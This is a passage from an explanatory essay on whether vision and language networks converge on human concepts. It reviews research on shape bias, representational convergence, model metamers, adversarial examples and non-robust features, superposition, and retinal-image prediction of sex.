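### Shape and other cues in newer models

Newer kinds of model give very different results on the original pictures. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, found that most of the vision-language models they tested, which answer questions about pictures in words, chose shape more often than texture. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) reports that three image generators matched people when researchers turned them into classifiers by choosing the label that made a given picture most probable.

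| | Answers that went by shape |
|---|---|
| People | 96% |
| ResNet50, ordinary training | 22% |
| ResNet50, trained on repainted pictures | 81% |
| CLIP | about 60% |
| Vision-language models of 2023–24, answering questions | 53–74% |
| Image generators used as classifiers | 92–99% |

How a network is trained seems to matter more than how recent it is. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), standard networks trained on a small version of ImageNet still favoured texture, while networks that also learned from language shifted towards shape. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (2025) describes a curriculum in which sharpness, contrast and colour improve during training as they do in a growing child's vision. Networks trained this way relied heavily on shape and behaved more like people on every test the researchers tried.

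A network's score for preferring shape can rise merely because it gets worse at recognising texture, so the score does not show how well it recognises shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using pairs of pictures made from the same sixteen square tiles. In one pair, the tiles form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other. A network gets credit only if it recognises both pictures, so local texture alone cannot help it, and guessing succeeds less than 2% of the time. Two networks with similar accuracy on ImageNet, 75–76%, scored 24% and 78% on this test. Training on repainted pictures, which had greatly increased the preference for shape, barely improved this score. The best of the 86 models approached human performance.

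Even models that match people on shape may differ from them on other cues. *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) tested current open-weight vision-language models and more than 54,000 people on seven new kinds of cue conflict. One kind of picture combined the coarse, blurry pattern of one object with the fine detail of another. A second kind had the name of one object written across a photograph of a different one. The table shows how often people and three of the models chose the first cue in five of the conflicts.

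| | People | Gemma-4-12B | InternVL3.5-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse pattern or fine detail | 79.5% | 44.1% | 60.4% | 55.8% |
| Pictured object or written word | 67.5% | 93.4% | 56.7% | 88.0% |
| Foreground or background | 59.5% | 51.9% | 54.4% | 52.9% |
| Left or right | 51.2% | 72.2% | 47.2% | 53.3% |
| Top or bottom | 50.5% | 69.1% | 34.8% | 62.3% |

The models differ from one another about as much as they differ from people, so they share no single way of weighing these cues. Some of the differences are only defaults that instructions can change. When Gavrikov and colleagues told the models to go by the written word, the models did so more than 98% of the time. But when told to go by the coarse pattern, the four models with detailed results did so only 57–68% of the time, and tests of the models' activations suggest that the image-processing part passes on very little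 information about some cues. So models, like people, may leave a cue unused either because they favour another or because they have trouble extracting it. People can perceive and describe all of these cues, so the experiment cannot reveal any that people lack.

### Why concepts might converge

Some researchers expect capable learners to end up with largely the same concepts, whatever their design. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, calls this the natural abstraction hypothesis. A gear consists of an enormous number of atoms, but its angle of rotation is usually enough to predict its effect on the rest of a machine. The angle is an abstraction, a short summary of the information that matters elsewhere in the system. Wentworth hypothesizes that most physical systems have such summaries, that a wide variety of learners will find roughly the same ones, and that people's everyday concepts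 are among them. If he is right, a network trained to predict scenes containing trees should develop a fairly simple internal counterpart of "tree".

The hypothesis allows for people with different experiences to have different concepts. A culture that has never encountered snow will probably have no concept of it, but its members would quickly acquire one if they moved somewhere snowy. In a weaker version of the hypothesis, only a limited set of abstractions is useful, and which of them a learner uses depends on its tools and goals. A network and a person might then both have natural concepts but share few of them.

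*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that networks' representations, the patterns of activity with which they encode their inputs, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even across different designs, tasks and types of data. A photograph and its caption come from the same event, so a network that models either photographs or captions well enough should end up modelling the events behind them. The paper also argues that few representations work well for many tasks at once, and that larger networks are more likely to reach the best one. If so, networks should become more alike as they grow and take on more tasks.

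Researchers cannot compare two networks unit by unit, because the units have no common order or meaning. Instead, Huh and colleagues compare which inputs the networks treat as similar. For each of n pictures, they list the k other pictures with the most similar activations in network A, make the same list for network B, and see how many entries the lists share. If N_A(i) and N_B(i) are the lists for picture i, the alignment score is

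$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}.$$

They applied this measure to 78 vision models and found that the ones that did well on a wide range of tasks were more alike than the ones that did badly. They also compared vision models with language models by giving the vision models pictures from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more it agreed with the vision models about which items were similar.

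However, the highest agreement score between vision and language models was only about 0.16, meaning that on average more than eight in ten of the neighbours on one model's list were missing from the other's. That score is still well above chance, which would be about 0.01 for lists of ten neighbours among a thousand items.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that part of the apparent convergence comes from how researchers measure it. Many similarity measures combine the correlations between every unit in one network and every unit in another. In a limited sample, even unrelated units have small accidental correlations, and larger networks have more of them, which raises their similarity scores. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which favours deep networks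 because they have more chances of a close match by luck.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs so that one network's activations for a picture were paired with the other's activations for a random picture. They then recalculated the similarity, repeating the search for the best layers, to see how high it would be without any real relationship. After this correction, the trend towards convergence largely disappeared for measures that compare the whole arrangement of inputs. The networks still agreed about nearest neighbours, but not about the distances between them. Two networks might agree that a husky's closest neighbour is a wolf, for example, without agreeing on how close they are. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) likewise notes that the link between performance and similarity is limited to the nearest-neighbour measure.

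Philosophical critics have asked what the networks are supposed to be converging on. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that networks come to share structure, but argues that representations cannot converge to the probability distribution of events in the world, because that distribution is not a representation. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises an older problem about how to determine what a pattern of activity represents. Suppose a pattern occurs for dogs and, in poor light, for foxes. It might represent dogs and sometimes be mistaken, or represent "dog, or fox in poor light" and always be right. Correlations between networks cannot show which is true, because two networks could share the pattern either way.

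### Pictures that match only for the network

Networks that group natural pictures as people do can still differ greatly from people on other inputs, as Jenelle Feather and colleagues showed in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023). In colour science, metamers are physically different lights that look the same to an observer. Feather and colleagues made pictures and sounds that were metamers for a network in a similar sense.

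Researchers recorded a network's activations at one layer for a natural picture, such as one of a dog. They then adjusted the pixels of random noise until it produced nearly the same activations at that layer. The network classified the new picture, called a metamer, as a dog too, because its later processing depends on those activations. People could usually recognise metamers matched at an early layer but mostly could not recognise those matched at a late layer, which often looked like noise. Other networks often failed to recognise the metamers as well, which is hard to reconcile with a strong version of convergence. Training networks to resist adversarial examples made their metamers easier for people to recognise, though still not as easy as natural pictures.

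The experiment shows that the late layer did not retain enough about the dog for a person to recognise one. But these pictures are extremely unusual inputs. As Freiesleben notes, the best possible predictor is defined only for inputs that can occur, so training does little to determine how a network responds to the rest. A network might recognise dogs by their ears in every real photograph and still respond to a strange pattern that never appears in one. The metamers are therefore consistent with Huh and colleagues' results, which come from natural pictures and captions, but they show how little we can infer from those results about other inputs.

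### What agreement would show

Networks could also converge with one another without converging on human concepts. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) states the further prediction needed to extend convergence to humans. If brains share the ideal representation that models approach, the factors that push models towards it should also make them more similar to brains.

Zirui Chen and Michael Bonner (2025) tested the connection for vision in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*. They took many dimensions, or directions in the activations of different networks, and measured how well other networks' activations could predict each one and how well each one matched brain scans of people looking at natural images. The dimensions that the networks shared also matched the brain best. Reducing a network to fewer than ten of its most widely shared dimensions had little effect on its overall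 similarity to the brain.

This is good evidence for a common core, but it does not show what the other dimensions do. Some may be noise or quirks of a particular training run. Others may be useful features that only a few networks have learned and that people do not use. To tell these apart, researchers would have to test whether each dimension improves predictions on new data, which similarity to a brain scan does not show.

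Similarity scores also give more weight to features that vary a lot, so a score can be high even when many features are not shared. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two networks each have 1,000 independent features. Ten are shared and have a variance of 9 each, while the other 990 differ between the networks and have a variance of 0.01 each. The shared features then account for about 90% of the average squared distance between inputs (90 out of 99.9), so largely the same inputs will be similar in both networks, even though 99% of their features are different.

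People may be the source of the concepts that networks share with them. Photographers choose what to photograph, and the labels and captions in most training sets use human categories. CLIP, which learned from captions, came closest to people in the tests by Burgert and colleagues, as one would expect if language passes on human concepts. But labels and captions cannot be the whole explanation, because some of the best models in the experiment with rearranged tiles were DINOv2 networks, which learned from pictures alone. Doshi and colleagues report a score of 61% for one of them, compared with 24% for a similar network that learned from human labels.

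Even if the natural abstraction hypothesis is correct, it doesn't contradict Freiesleben's speculation about numbers. It predicts that learners with similar data will find similar concepts, but networks can have data that people never see. Wentworth expects machines to use some concepts that are unfamiliar to people, but thinks people will mostly be able to use them too, at least until machines have enough computing power for concepts that cannot fit in a human brain. Quantum mechanics is a precedent for unfamiliar concepts that people can learn. Nobody had it in 1800, and it predicts the behaviour of atoms far better than the concepts people had then, but physics students now learn it, with some difficulty.

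## What do adversarial examples show about features people cannot see?

Networks and people share many features, but networks may also use some that people do not. The best-known evidence for such features comes from adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that networks misclassify. Freiesleben takes them as a sign that networks rely on cues people ignore. A misclassification alone doesn't establish this, because it could be a plain malfunction. The tiny change must also add something that predicts the wrong class in ordinary photographs.

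To make a network classify a picture of a dog as a cat, an attacker calculates whether brightening or darkening each pixel would lower the network's loss for the label "cat". The attacker shifts all the pixels slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats this many times, keeping the picture within a fixed distance ε of the original. Ilyas and colleagues did this with CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes. They set ε to 0.5, measuring distance as the square root of the summed squared changes, with brightness running from 0 to 1. Each picture consists of 3,072 numbers, so a change of this size spread evenly over them would alter each by about 0.009, or roughly two of the usual 256 brightness levels.

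### Robust and non-robust features

A feature is useful, in the sense defined earlier, if its values tend to go with the correct label. Ilyas and colleagues call it robustly useful if it stays useful after an attacker has made the most damaging allowed change to every picture. If Δ(x) is the set of allowed changes to picture x, this means that for some γ above zero,

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\;\ge\;\gamma .$$

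The "inf" selects the change δ that lowers y·f the most. A useful, non-robust feature helps classify ordinary pictures, but the attacker can reverse its link to the label, so the left-hand side is below zero. In the earlier example of 900 faint cues, their average has a usefulness of 0.95, and shifting every cue by 0.2 lowers it to −0.95. The same shift lowers the usefulness of the laces only from 0.9 to 0.7.

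Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, works out what makes a feature fragile when it is a weighted sum of pixels. If a is the list of weights and σ is the standard deviation of the sum across natural pictures, the feature's usefulness under attack is

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\cdot f(x)\,]\;-\;\varepsilon\,\frac{\lVert a\rVert}{\sigma}.$$

The subtracted term is the furthest the attacker can push the feature, measured in units of the feature's natural spread. A sum that varies little between natural pictures is therefore fragile, because even a small push is large by comparison. Goh plotted a set of such sums for telling trucks from frogs. The ones that captured fine detail were less robust but also less useful, and no single sum in the set was clearly both useful and non-robust. Goh had to add up many weak ones to get a feature that was both.

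The definition involves people only through the choice of Δ, which researchers keep small enough that a viewer would give the changed picture the same label. If a feature reverses and the answers people give stay the same, people evidently don't use that feature, at least for this task. This doesn't show whether they could see it. A different choice of Δ would also make different features count as non-robust.

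### Training on pictures that look mislabelled

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether adversarial changes contain anything useful. They trained an ordinary network, then chose a wrong class for each training picture and changed the picture slightly until the network assigned it to that class. They also replaced the picture's label with the wrong class. A picture of a dog might now be labelled "cat", and a person would see what looked like an ordinary dog picture with the wrong label.

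Next, they trained a new network from scratch on these pictures alone and tested it on normal pictures with correct labels. If the changes were just malfunctions of the first network, the new one should have learned nothing useful. They ran the experiment on CIFAR-10 and on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine broader classes such as dogs, birds and insects. In one version, they chose each target at random. In the other, they chose it based on the original class, so that, for example, every cat got the target "deer" and every dog got "frog".

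| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Normal pictures, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Changed pictures, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Changed pictures, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would be right 10% of the time on CIFAR-10. So the new network learned something about real cats from pictures in which a person would see no cat, or in which every visible cat was mislabeled.

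The version with random targets has a weakness, which *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) explains with a simple case. Suppose a robust feature f is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attacker can shift it by at most 0.1. After random relabelling, f has no correlation with the labels. But the attacker pushes f up by 0.1 whenever the new label is "cat" and down by 0.1 whenever it is "dog", which creates a small correlation. A new network could learn from this correlation that a high f means "cat", a rule that uses a familiar feature and works very well on normal pictures.

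*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) measured how much this could matter. Goh took ten features from a simple linear classifier that resists small changes, and trained another linear classifier on the random-target pictures using only those ten. The second classifier was right on 23.5% of normal CIFAR-10 pictures. Goh presents this as at least 23.5 points out of 88, but 88% matches the result for Restricted ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the network of Ilyas and colleagues reached 63.3%, so leakage could account for a larger share than Goh's comparison suggests. However, guessing accounts for 10 of the 23.5 points. Goh calls the figure a weak lower bound, since more complicated robust features might leak more.

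Leakage can't explain the fixed-target result. If every cat has the label "dog" and every dog the label "cat", a shift of 0.1 leaves f at 0.9 for pictures labelled "dog" and −0.9 for pictures labelled "cat". Anything the new network learns from f will make it wrong on normal pictures. When Goh repeated the measurement on the fixed-target pictures, the ten robust features gave an accuracy of 6.8%, which is worse than guessing. The 43.7% must therefore come from features that the small changes reversed.

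This version also shows which kind of feature the new network relied on more. A normal picture of a cat has a cat's robust features, which the network has learned to label "deer", and a cat's non-robust features, which it has learned to label "cat". The answers of Ilyas and colleagues' network matched the non-robust features 43.7% of the time and the robust ones 16.2%. They then made the changes with a robust network, which should leave non-robust features mostly alone. With fixed targets, a new network trained on these images gave answers that matched the robust features 65.5% of the time and the correct label only 5.8%.

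Goh also objects that the definition of a non-robust feature is too broad. Mixing a robust, useful feature with one that is useless and easy to change gives a feature that is useful because of the first and fragile because of the second. The mixture meets the definition even though nothing new has been found. The experiment with fixed targets is better evidence than the definition would suggest. Engstrom and colleagues concede that the definition allows such mixtures, but point out that they could not produce the experiment's result. The attacker would reverse only the useless ingredient, so the useful one would still go with the wrong label and the new network would fail on normal pictures.

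### Removing the fragile features

If fragile features in the data make networks vulnerable, removing them from the data should make networks robust. Ilyas and colleagues tried this using adversarial training, in which a network learns from pictures that an attacker has changed in the most damaging way. A feature that the attacker can reverse doesn't help lower the loss on these pictures, so the network learns not to rely on it.

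They used a network trained this way to build a "robustified" data set. For each training picture, say of a frog, they started from another picture chosen at random and adjusted its pixels until it produced nearly the same activations as the frog picture in the robust network's second-to-last layer. They labelled the result "frog". It should contain the features that the robust network uses to recognise frogs, while its other features come from the random starting picture and have no link to the label. They made a non-robust data set by the same method, using an ordinary network. Its pictures looked more like the random starting pictures than like the labelled class.

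They then trained new networks on each set in the ordinary way, without any attacker. The last two columns give accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks of two sizes.

| Training | Normal pictures | Attack of size 0.25 | Attack of size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original pictures | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0% |
| Adversarial, original pictures | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, robustified pictures | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
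| Ordinary, non-robust pictures | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0% |

Ordinary training on the robustified pictures gave a network that was much harder to fool, so vulnerability depends at least partly on the data. But this network was far less robust than the adversarially trained network used to make the pictures. The gap was wider when Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the comparison with a different attack, which could change each pixel by up to 8 brightness levels. The adversarially trained network was right 61.6% of the time, and the network trained on robustified pictures was right 2.0% of the time. They also found that the procedure for making robustified pictures removes only some of the non-robust features.

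The accuracy of 87.7% in the last row is high for pictures that mostly look like something else. But an ordinary network also uses robust features, and matching its activations could copy traces of them, so the result doesn't show that networks get most of their ordinary accuracy from non-robust features.

### Do these features work outside one benchmark?

A feature that predicts well on CIFAR-10 could still be a quirk of CIFAR-10. Ilyas and colleagues checked this with a test set that other researchers had collected later. Networks trained with random targets classified 55% of it correctly, and networks trained with fixed targets classified 44% correctly. These results rule out some quirks of the original test pictures as the explanation, but the new set was meant to resemble the old one, so it tests the features on only a slightly different population.

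In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026), Mouton, Rabe and colleagues repeated the relabelling experiment on five sets of small medical images, including tissue slides, chest X-rays and scans of the retina. The new networks did much better than chance on all five. On the tissue slides, for example, they reached 59% accuracy, where guessing gives 11%. Some of this could be due to leakage, because the experiment used only random targets. The paper also reports that adversarial training, which discourages the use of non-robust features, reduced accuracy on the tissue slides from 89% to 76%, a comparison that leakage doesn't affect.

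The order reversed when they tested the same networks on images with added noise, blur, altered contrast or compression. The ordinary network fell to 25% on the tissue slides and 28% on the retinal scans, while the adversarially trained one kept 46% and 61%. Networks trained only on non-robust features generally fell almost to chance, except on chest X-rays. So most of these features did not survive a poorer image. But blurring also destroys meaningful fine detail, such as the knit of a sweater. Clean images from another hospital would be a better test of whether the features are spurious, and Mouton and colleagues name independently collected data as a next step.

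Non-robust features may sometimes cause errors even on unaltered images. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies a set of ordinary test images on which robust networks do better than standard ones, and attributes the standard networks' errors to these features. Such errors are to be expected, since a cue that is right most of the time is still wrong on some images.

### Some adversarial examples are only malfunctions

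The relabelling experiment shows that some adversarial changes contain useful features, but Nakkiran (2019) showed in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* that others do not. Nakkiran trained one network as the target of the attack and ten more of the same design from different random starting weights. At each step, the attacker changed the picture to push the target towards the wrong class while keeping the other ten on the right one. A pattern that predicts "cat" should affect all eleven networks, so this procedure steers the attack away from such patterns and towards weaknesses that only the target has.

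Nakkiran's changed pictures fooled the target network about 99% of the time, but they made a freshly trained network give the same wrong answer only 1–2% of the time. For ordinary attacks, that second figure was 52% or 83%, depending on the measure used for the size of the change. Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment with fixed targets.

| Changes used to make the training pictures | Answers that matched the correct label | Answers that matched the shifted label |
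|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attack, limit on each pixel | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Ordinary attack, limit on total change | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's attack, limit on each pixel | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Nakkiran's attack, limit on total change | 2.8% | 70.8% |

With Nakkiran's changes, the new network learned to call cats "deer", as a person would have from the same pictures, and it learned nothing about real deer from the changes. The rows for ordinary attacks also show that when Nakkiran limited the change to each pixel, the new network followed the visible features more often than the hidden ones, the opposite of what Ilyas and colleagues had found. Which features a network follows in this experiment evidently depends on the details of the attack.

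Nakkiran also built a task that has no fragile features. The pictures are all black or all white, with a little noise in each pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. Brightness separates the two classes by a wide margin. After one pass through the training data, a standard network is robust. If training continues until the network has memorised nearly all the wrong labels, a change of one hundredth of the brightness range can flip its answer on almost any test picture.

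In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues say they never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features, and they point out that a footnote in the original paper says this. They claim that some do, so fixing networks' malfunctions would not eliminate adversarial examples. They also think Nakkiran's result supports their explanation of why adversarial examples often fool several networks at once, which is that networks trained on similar data learn similar fragile features. If so, changes that carry those features should fool other networks and also be learnable. Nakkiran's changes did neither, as the explanation predicts for changes that carry no such features.

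This reply seems right, but it limits what we can learn about unfamiliar cues from adversarial examples. An invisible change that fools a network is evidence of a hidden feature only if someone also shows that another network can learn something true about normal pictures from it. Freiesleben's argument needs at least one case that passes this test, and the fixed-target experiment provides one. Counting every way of fooling a network would greatly overstate the number of features.

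Crawford and colleagues tried to sort individual adversarial examples into the two kinds. For each attacked network, they trained four others of the same design and measured how far each adversarial change moved the four networks' joint output. A score of 1 means the change moved the output as far as replacing the picture with a real one from the wrong class would, and a score near 0 means the change affected only the attacked network. When attacks were limited to the smallest changes, a sizeable share of the successful examples scored near 0. When larger changes were allowed, most successful examples appeared to use features.

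The two kinds of adversarial example also behave differently when someone crops, flips, rotates or recolours the picture slightly. Ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong label 95% of the time, while examples built with Nakkiran's method went back to the correct label 86% of the time. Crawford and colleagues expect a continuum between the two kinds. If one network had learned a useful feature that the other four missed, a change that used it would look like a malfunction on their score.

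### A test with other ways of training

All of these experiments train networks on labelled pictures. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, argue that a truly useful feature should also help networks that learn in other ways. They compare non-robust features to a backdoor, a meaningless mark that someone plants in training pictures so that networks associate it with a label. A network can use the mark to classify pictures even though it reveals nothing about the things they show.

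Li and colleagues made robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 by matching activations, as in the robustified data set. They trained networks on each version in four ways, one with labels and three without. The three without labels were contrastive learning, where a network learns to recognise two altered copies of the same picture as a pair; masked image modelling, where it fills in missing patches; and diffusion, where it removes added noise. After each kind of training, they fitted a linear readout to measure how well the network's activations could predict the class. They divided each accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieves on the original pictures and kept the lowest of the four ratios.

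This worst-case score was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. Under contrastive learning alone, non-robust features scored 0.433. Adversarial examples also transferred well between networks of different designs that had learned from labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one training method.

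This seems too strict a test of whether the features are real. The three methods without labels don't train a network to find what distinguishes cats from dogs. A network that fills in missing patches has to get the large, visible parts of the picture right, and in the non-robust pictures those parts come from a random starting picture unrelated to the label. A faint pattern would barely affect the network's loss, even if it predicted the class perfectly. Contrastive learning adds crops and colour changes that may erase such patterns. We would therefore expect low scores whether or not the patterns predict anything in normal pictures. Taking the worst of four results also means that the least suitable method determines a feature's score.

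A backdoor mark predicts the label only in pictures where someone planted it, whereas the features in the fixed-target experiment still help networks classify unaltered pictures. These features might be artifacts of how cameras or software process images, as Buckner suggests, but they are part of the data.

Li and colleagues' result matters for the claim about concepts because a concept has to be reusable. The shape of a shoe, for example, helps with sorting shoes, drawing them and filling in a missing patch of an image. If non-robust features help only with assigning the labels they came from, they are features people do not use, but they are unlikely to be useful concepts. The evidence for this is limited because Li and colleagues varied the training method, not the task. A fairer test of reuse would be to train networks with new labels, such as "lives on a farm", and check whether the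 same non-robust features help.

### More features than dimensions

Adversarial examples might also result from how networks store their features. A layer with n units produces n numbers, which we can treat as a point in n-dimensional space, and each feature can have its own direction in that space. Only n directions can be at right angles to one another, but the number that can be almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) shows that small networks can use these extra directions to store more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition.

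Storing features this way makes them interfere. If feature i has direction v_i (of length one) and strength a_i, the layer's reading of feature j is

$$a_j+\sum_{i\neq j}a_i\,(v_i\cdot v_j).$$

The sum is the interference from other features, and it vanishes only if the other active features are at right angles to j. In one of Elhage and colleagues' examples, a network stores five features in two dimensions by pointing them at the corners of a pentagon. When one feature is active with strength 1, its two neighbours read 0.31 and the two features opposite read −0.81. The network can remove these false readings by subtracting a small constant and setting negative numbers to zero. But if both neighbours of an absent feature are active, the absent feature reads 0.62 and the two active ones read only 0.19 each. The arrangement works only if features are sparse, meaning each is absent from most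 inputs, so that such combinations are rare.

An attacker can produce rare combinations of features on purpose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 features, which may have nothing to do with cats, each overlap with the "cat" direction by 0.05. Raising one of them by 0.05 adds only 0.0025 to the reading for "cat", but raising all 200 by that amount adds 0.5.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested this idea with a toy network trained to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. When they made the features sparser, the network stored more of them and generally became easier to attack. Adversarial training made the network store fewer features and roughly halved the average interference between them.

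Gorton and Lewis also studied ResNet18, a real image network. Nobody knows all of its features, so they had to measure superposition indirectly. They trained sparse autoencoders, networks that try to rebuild a layer's activations from a small number of active features. This should be harder when the layer represents more features. As they had predicted, the autoencoders did better on adversarially trained versions of ResNet18. Strong attacks also activated 2.8 times as many features in the last layer as normal pictures did. They could not vary superposition directly in ResNet18, so they could not test whether it causes the network's vulnerability, or how much of it.

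Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, give more direct evidence. In their toy task, the correct answer is known after any change to the input, so they could tell a real adversarial example from a change that alters the true class. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attacks produced no adversarial examples. With fewer dimensions, attacks succeeded, and the changes they made to the input closely matched the predictions of the formula for interference. They also explain why attacks transfer between networks. An attack on one network fooled another 98% of the time when correlations in the data forced every network to arrange the features the same way, but only 5% of the time when the features were independent and different networks arranged them differently.

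The results for image classifiers were more mixed. When Stevinson and colleagues compressed the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two dimensions, interference predicted an attack's side effects on the other classes with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions the correlation was 0.16, although attacks still succeeded. They conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but isn't necessary.

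### Do the two explanations compete?

Superposition alone does not easily explain why a new network can learn about real cats from changes that make another network classify pictures as cats. If superposition explained everything, adversarial examples would be evidence about how networks store features, not about which features exist, and the changes would not have to contain anything typical of cats. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the changes contain interfering combinations of parts that are themselves useful. That may be true, but it would still mean that the changes contain something that helps with normal pictures, as in the features account.

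The explanations fit together better if they answer different questions. Fragile, predictive patterns in the data explain why a network can learn from relabelled pictures, while superposition partly explains why a network's reading of a feature is so easy to disturb. Stevinson and colleagues point out that the same feature could be robust if a network stores it at right angles to the directions that matter for the decision, and fragile otherwise. Interference specific to one network is also a plausible source of Nakkiran's adversarial examples, which fool one network but which other networks learn nothing from. However, Nakkiran's black and white squares show that memorising wrong labels can have the same effect.

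*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) proposes that adversarial training reduces a network's need for superposition by making it give up its non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store. Elimadi tested this in Gorton and Lewis's toy network by giving 30 of the 100 features a large amplitude (6.0), to make them robust, and the other 70 a small one (0.2). After adversarial training, the network had dropped exactly the 70 small-amplitude features at all four sparsity levels tested. With ordinary training, it dropped none at the two sparsest levels.

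The set-up makes this very clean result less surprising than it sounds. The attacker could change each input by a tenth of the average input length. At a sparsity of 0.9, where about three of the large features are active at a time, that is a change of roughly 0.9, while an active small feature has a value of about 0.19. The allowed change was therefore several times larger than any small feature. The network also had to reconstruct its input, without any labels, so the 70 features did not predict anything. They were non-robust in the sense that they were faint, whereas the features in the experiments of Ilyas and colleagues are both fragile and useful. Elimadi acknowledges that the toy features only approximate the original definition.

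Toy models can show that a mechanism is possible and what it would look like, because the experimenter knows every feature in advance. They can't show how many features a real image network stores, how strong its faint ones are, or which of them carry information about the class. Elimadi suggests using sparse autoencoders to look for the dropped features in real networks. If adversarial training of ResNet18 removed certain features, and those features also predicted the class in normal pictures, that would be much stronger evidence of a link between the two accounts.

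### Can people see any of it?

The relabelled pictures look mislabelled to people, and pictures that Li and colleagues built from noise to carry only non-robust features look like noise. Experiments suggest, however, that people are not completely blind to these features.

In the two experiments described earlier, people could often guess a network's wrong answer from a small visible disturbance, and disturbances designed for networks swayed viewers under time pressure. Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) found in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* that disturbances that fool networks also biased people's choices in the same direction. They think that people's and networks' shared sensitivity to certain complex statistics of natural images is a more likely cause than the design of a particular network.

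If so, the human visual system responds slightly to at least some of what adversarial changes contain, which weakens the idea of a sharp line between features that networks detect and features that people see. But a slight bias over many trials is very different from having a concept. Freiesleben's definition of a human concept requires people to be able to use it and communicate about it, and someone whose choices lean a little towards "cat" can't point to what caused the bias, describe it or use it deliberately.

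These experiments also measure how people react to changed pictures, whereas the finding about networks concerns what can be learned from them. The closest human equivalent of the relabelling experiment would use classes that people do not already know, such as kinds of cell. Volunteers would study pictures in which the visible features go with the wrong labels and the faint ones with the right labels. After long practice, they would sort normal pictures. If they chose the correct labels more often than chance, people could learn the faint features too. If they learned only the visible features, that would be better evidence of a difference between people and networks than the fact that the pictures look mislabelled.

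## What have networks found in medical images and faces that experts had not?

Medical images allow a more demanding comparison between networks and people than adversarial examples do. The people who missed the faint patterns in adversarial examples were mostly ordinary viewers looking at altered pictures. Ophthalmologists and radiologists spend years looking at unaltered pictures of eyes and chests, so if a network can predict something from those pictures that they cannot, it probably uses a cue that specialists don't. In a few cases, researchers have looked for the cue.

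### Sex from a photograph of the retina

A fundus photograph shows the back of the eye, including the retina, its blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Doctors use these photographs to look for disease, and did not expect them to reveal the patient's sex. Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues trained networks to predict sex, age, blood pressure and several other traits from the photographs of 284,335 patients (*Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, 2017). Some of the patients came from UK Biobank, a British health study whose participants are mostly white and mostly not diabetic. The rest came from EyePACS, an American screening service for diabetic eye disease, where most patients are Hispanic.

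The researchers tested the networks on 12,026 other patients from UK Biobank and 999 from EyePACS. For sex, the area under the curve (AUC) was 0.97 in both groups. The AUC is the chance that the network ranks a randomly chosen man and a randomly chosen woman in the right order, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The other predictions were less accurate. For UK Biobank patients, the networks' age estimates were off by 3.3 years on average, compared with 7.1 years for always guessing the mean age. The AUC for smoking in the same group was 0.71.

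To see which parts of the eye mattered, Poplin and colleagues trained smaller networks that produce heat maps. They asked ophthalmologists to describe what the maps highlighted in 100 photographs, without telling them what each network was predicting. The maps for age and blood pressure highlighted blood vessels, while those for sex mostly highlighted the optic disc. A heat map shows only where a cue is, so the cue for sex could be the size of the disc, its colour, or the way the vessels leave it. The smaller networks were less accurate than the ones that reached 0.97, so they may have used different cues.

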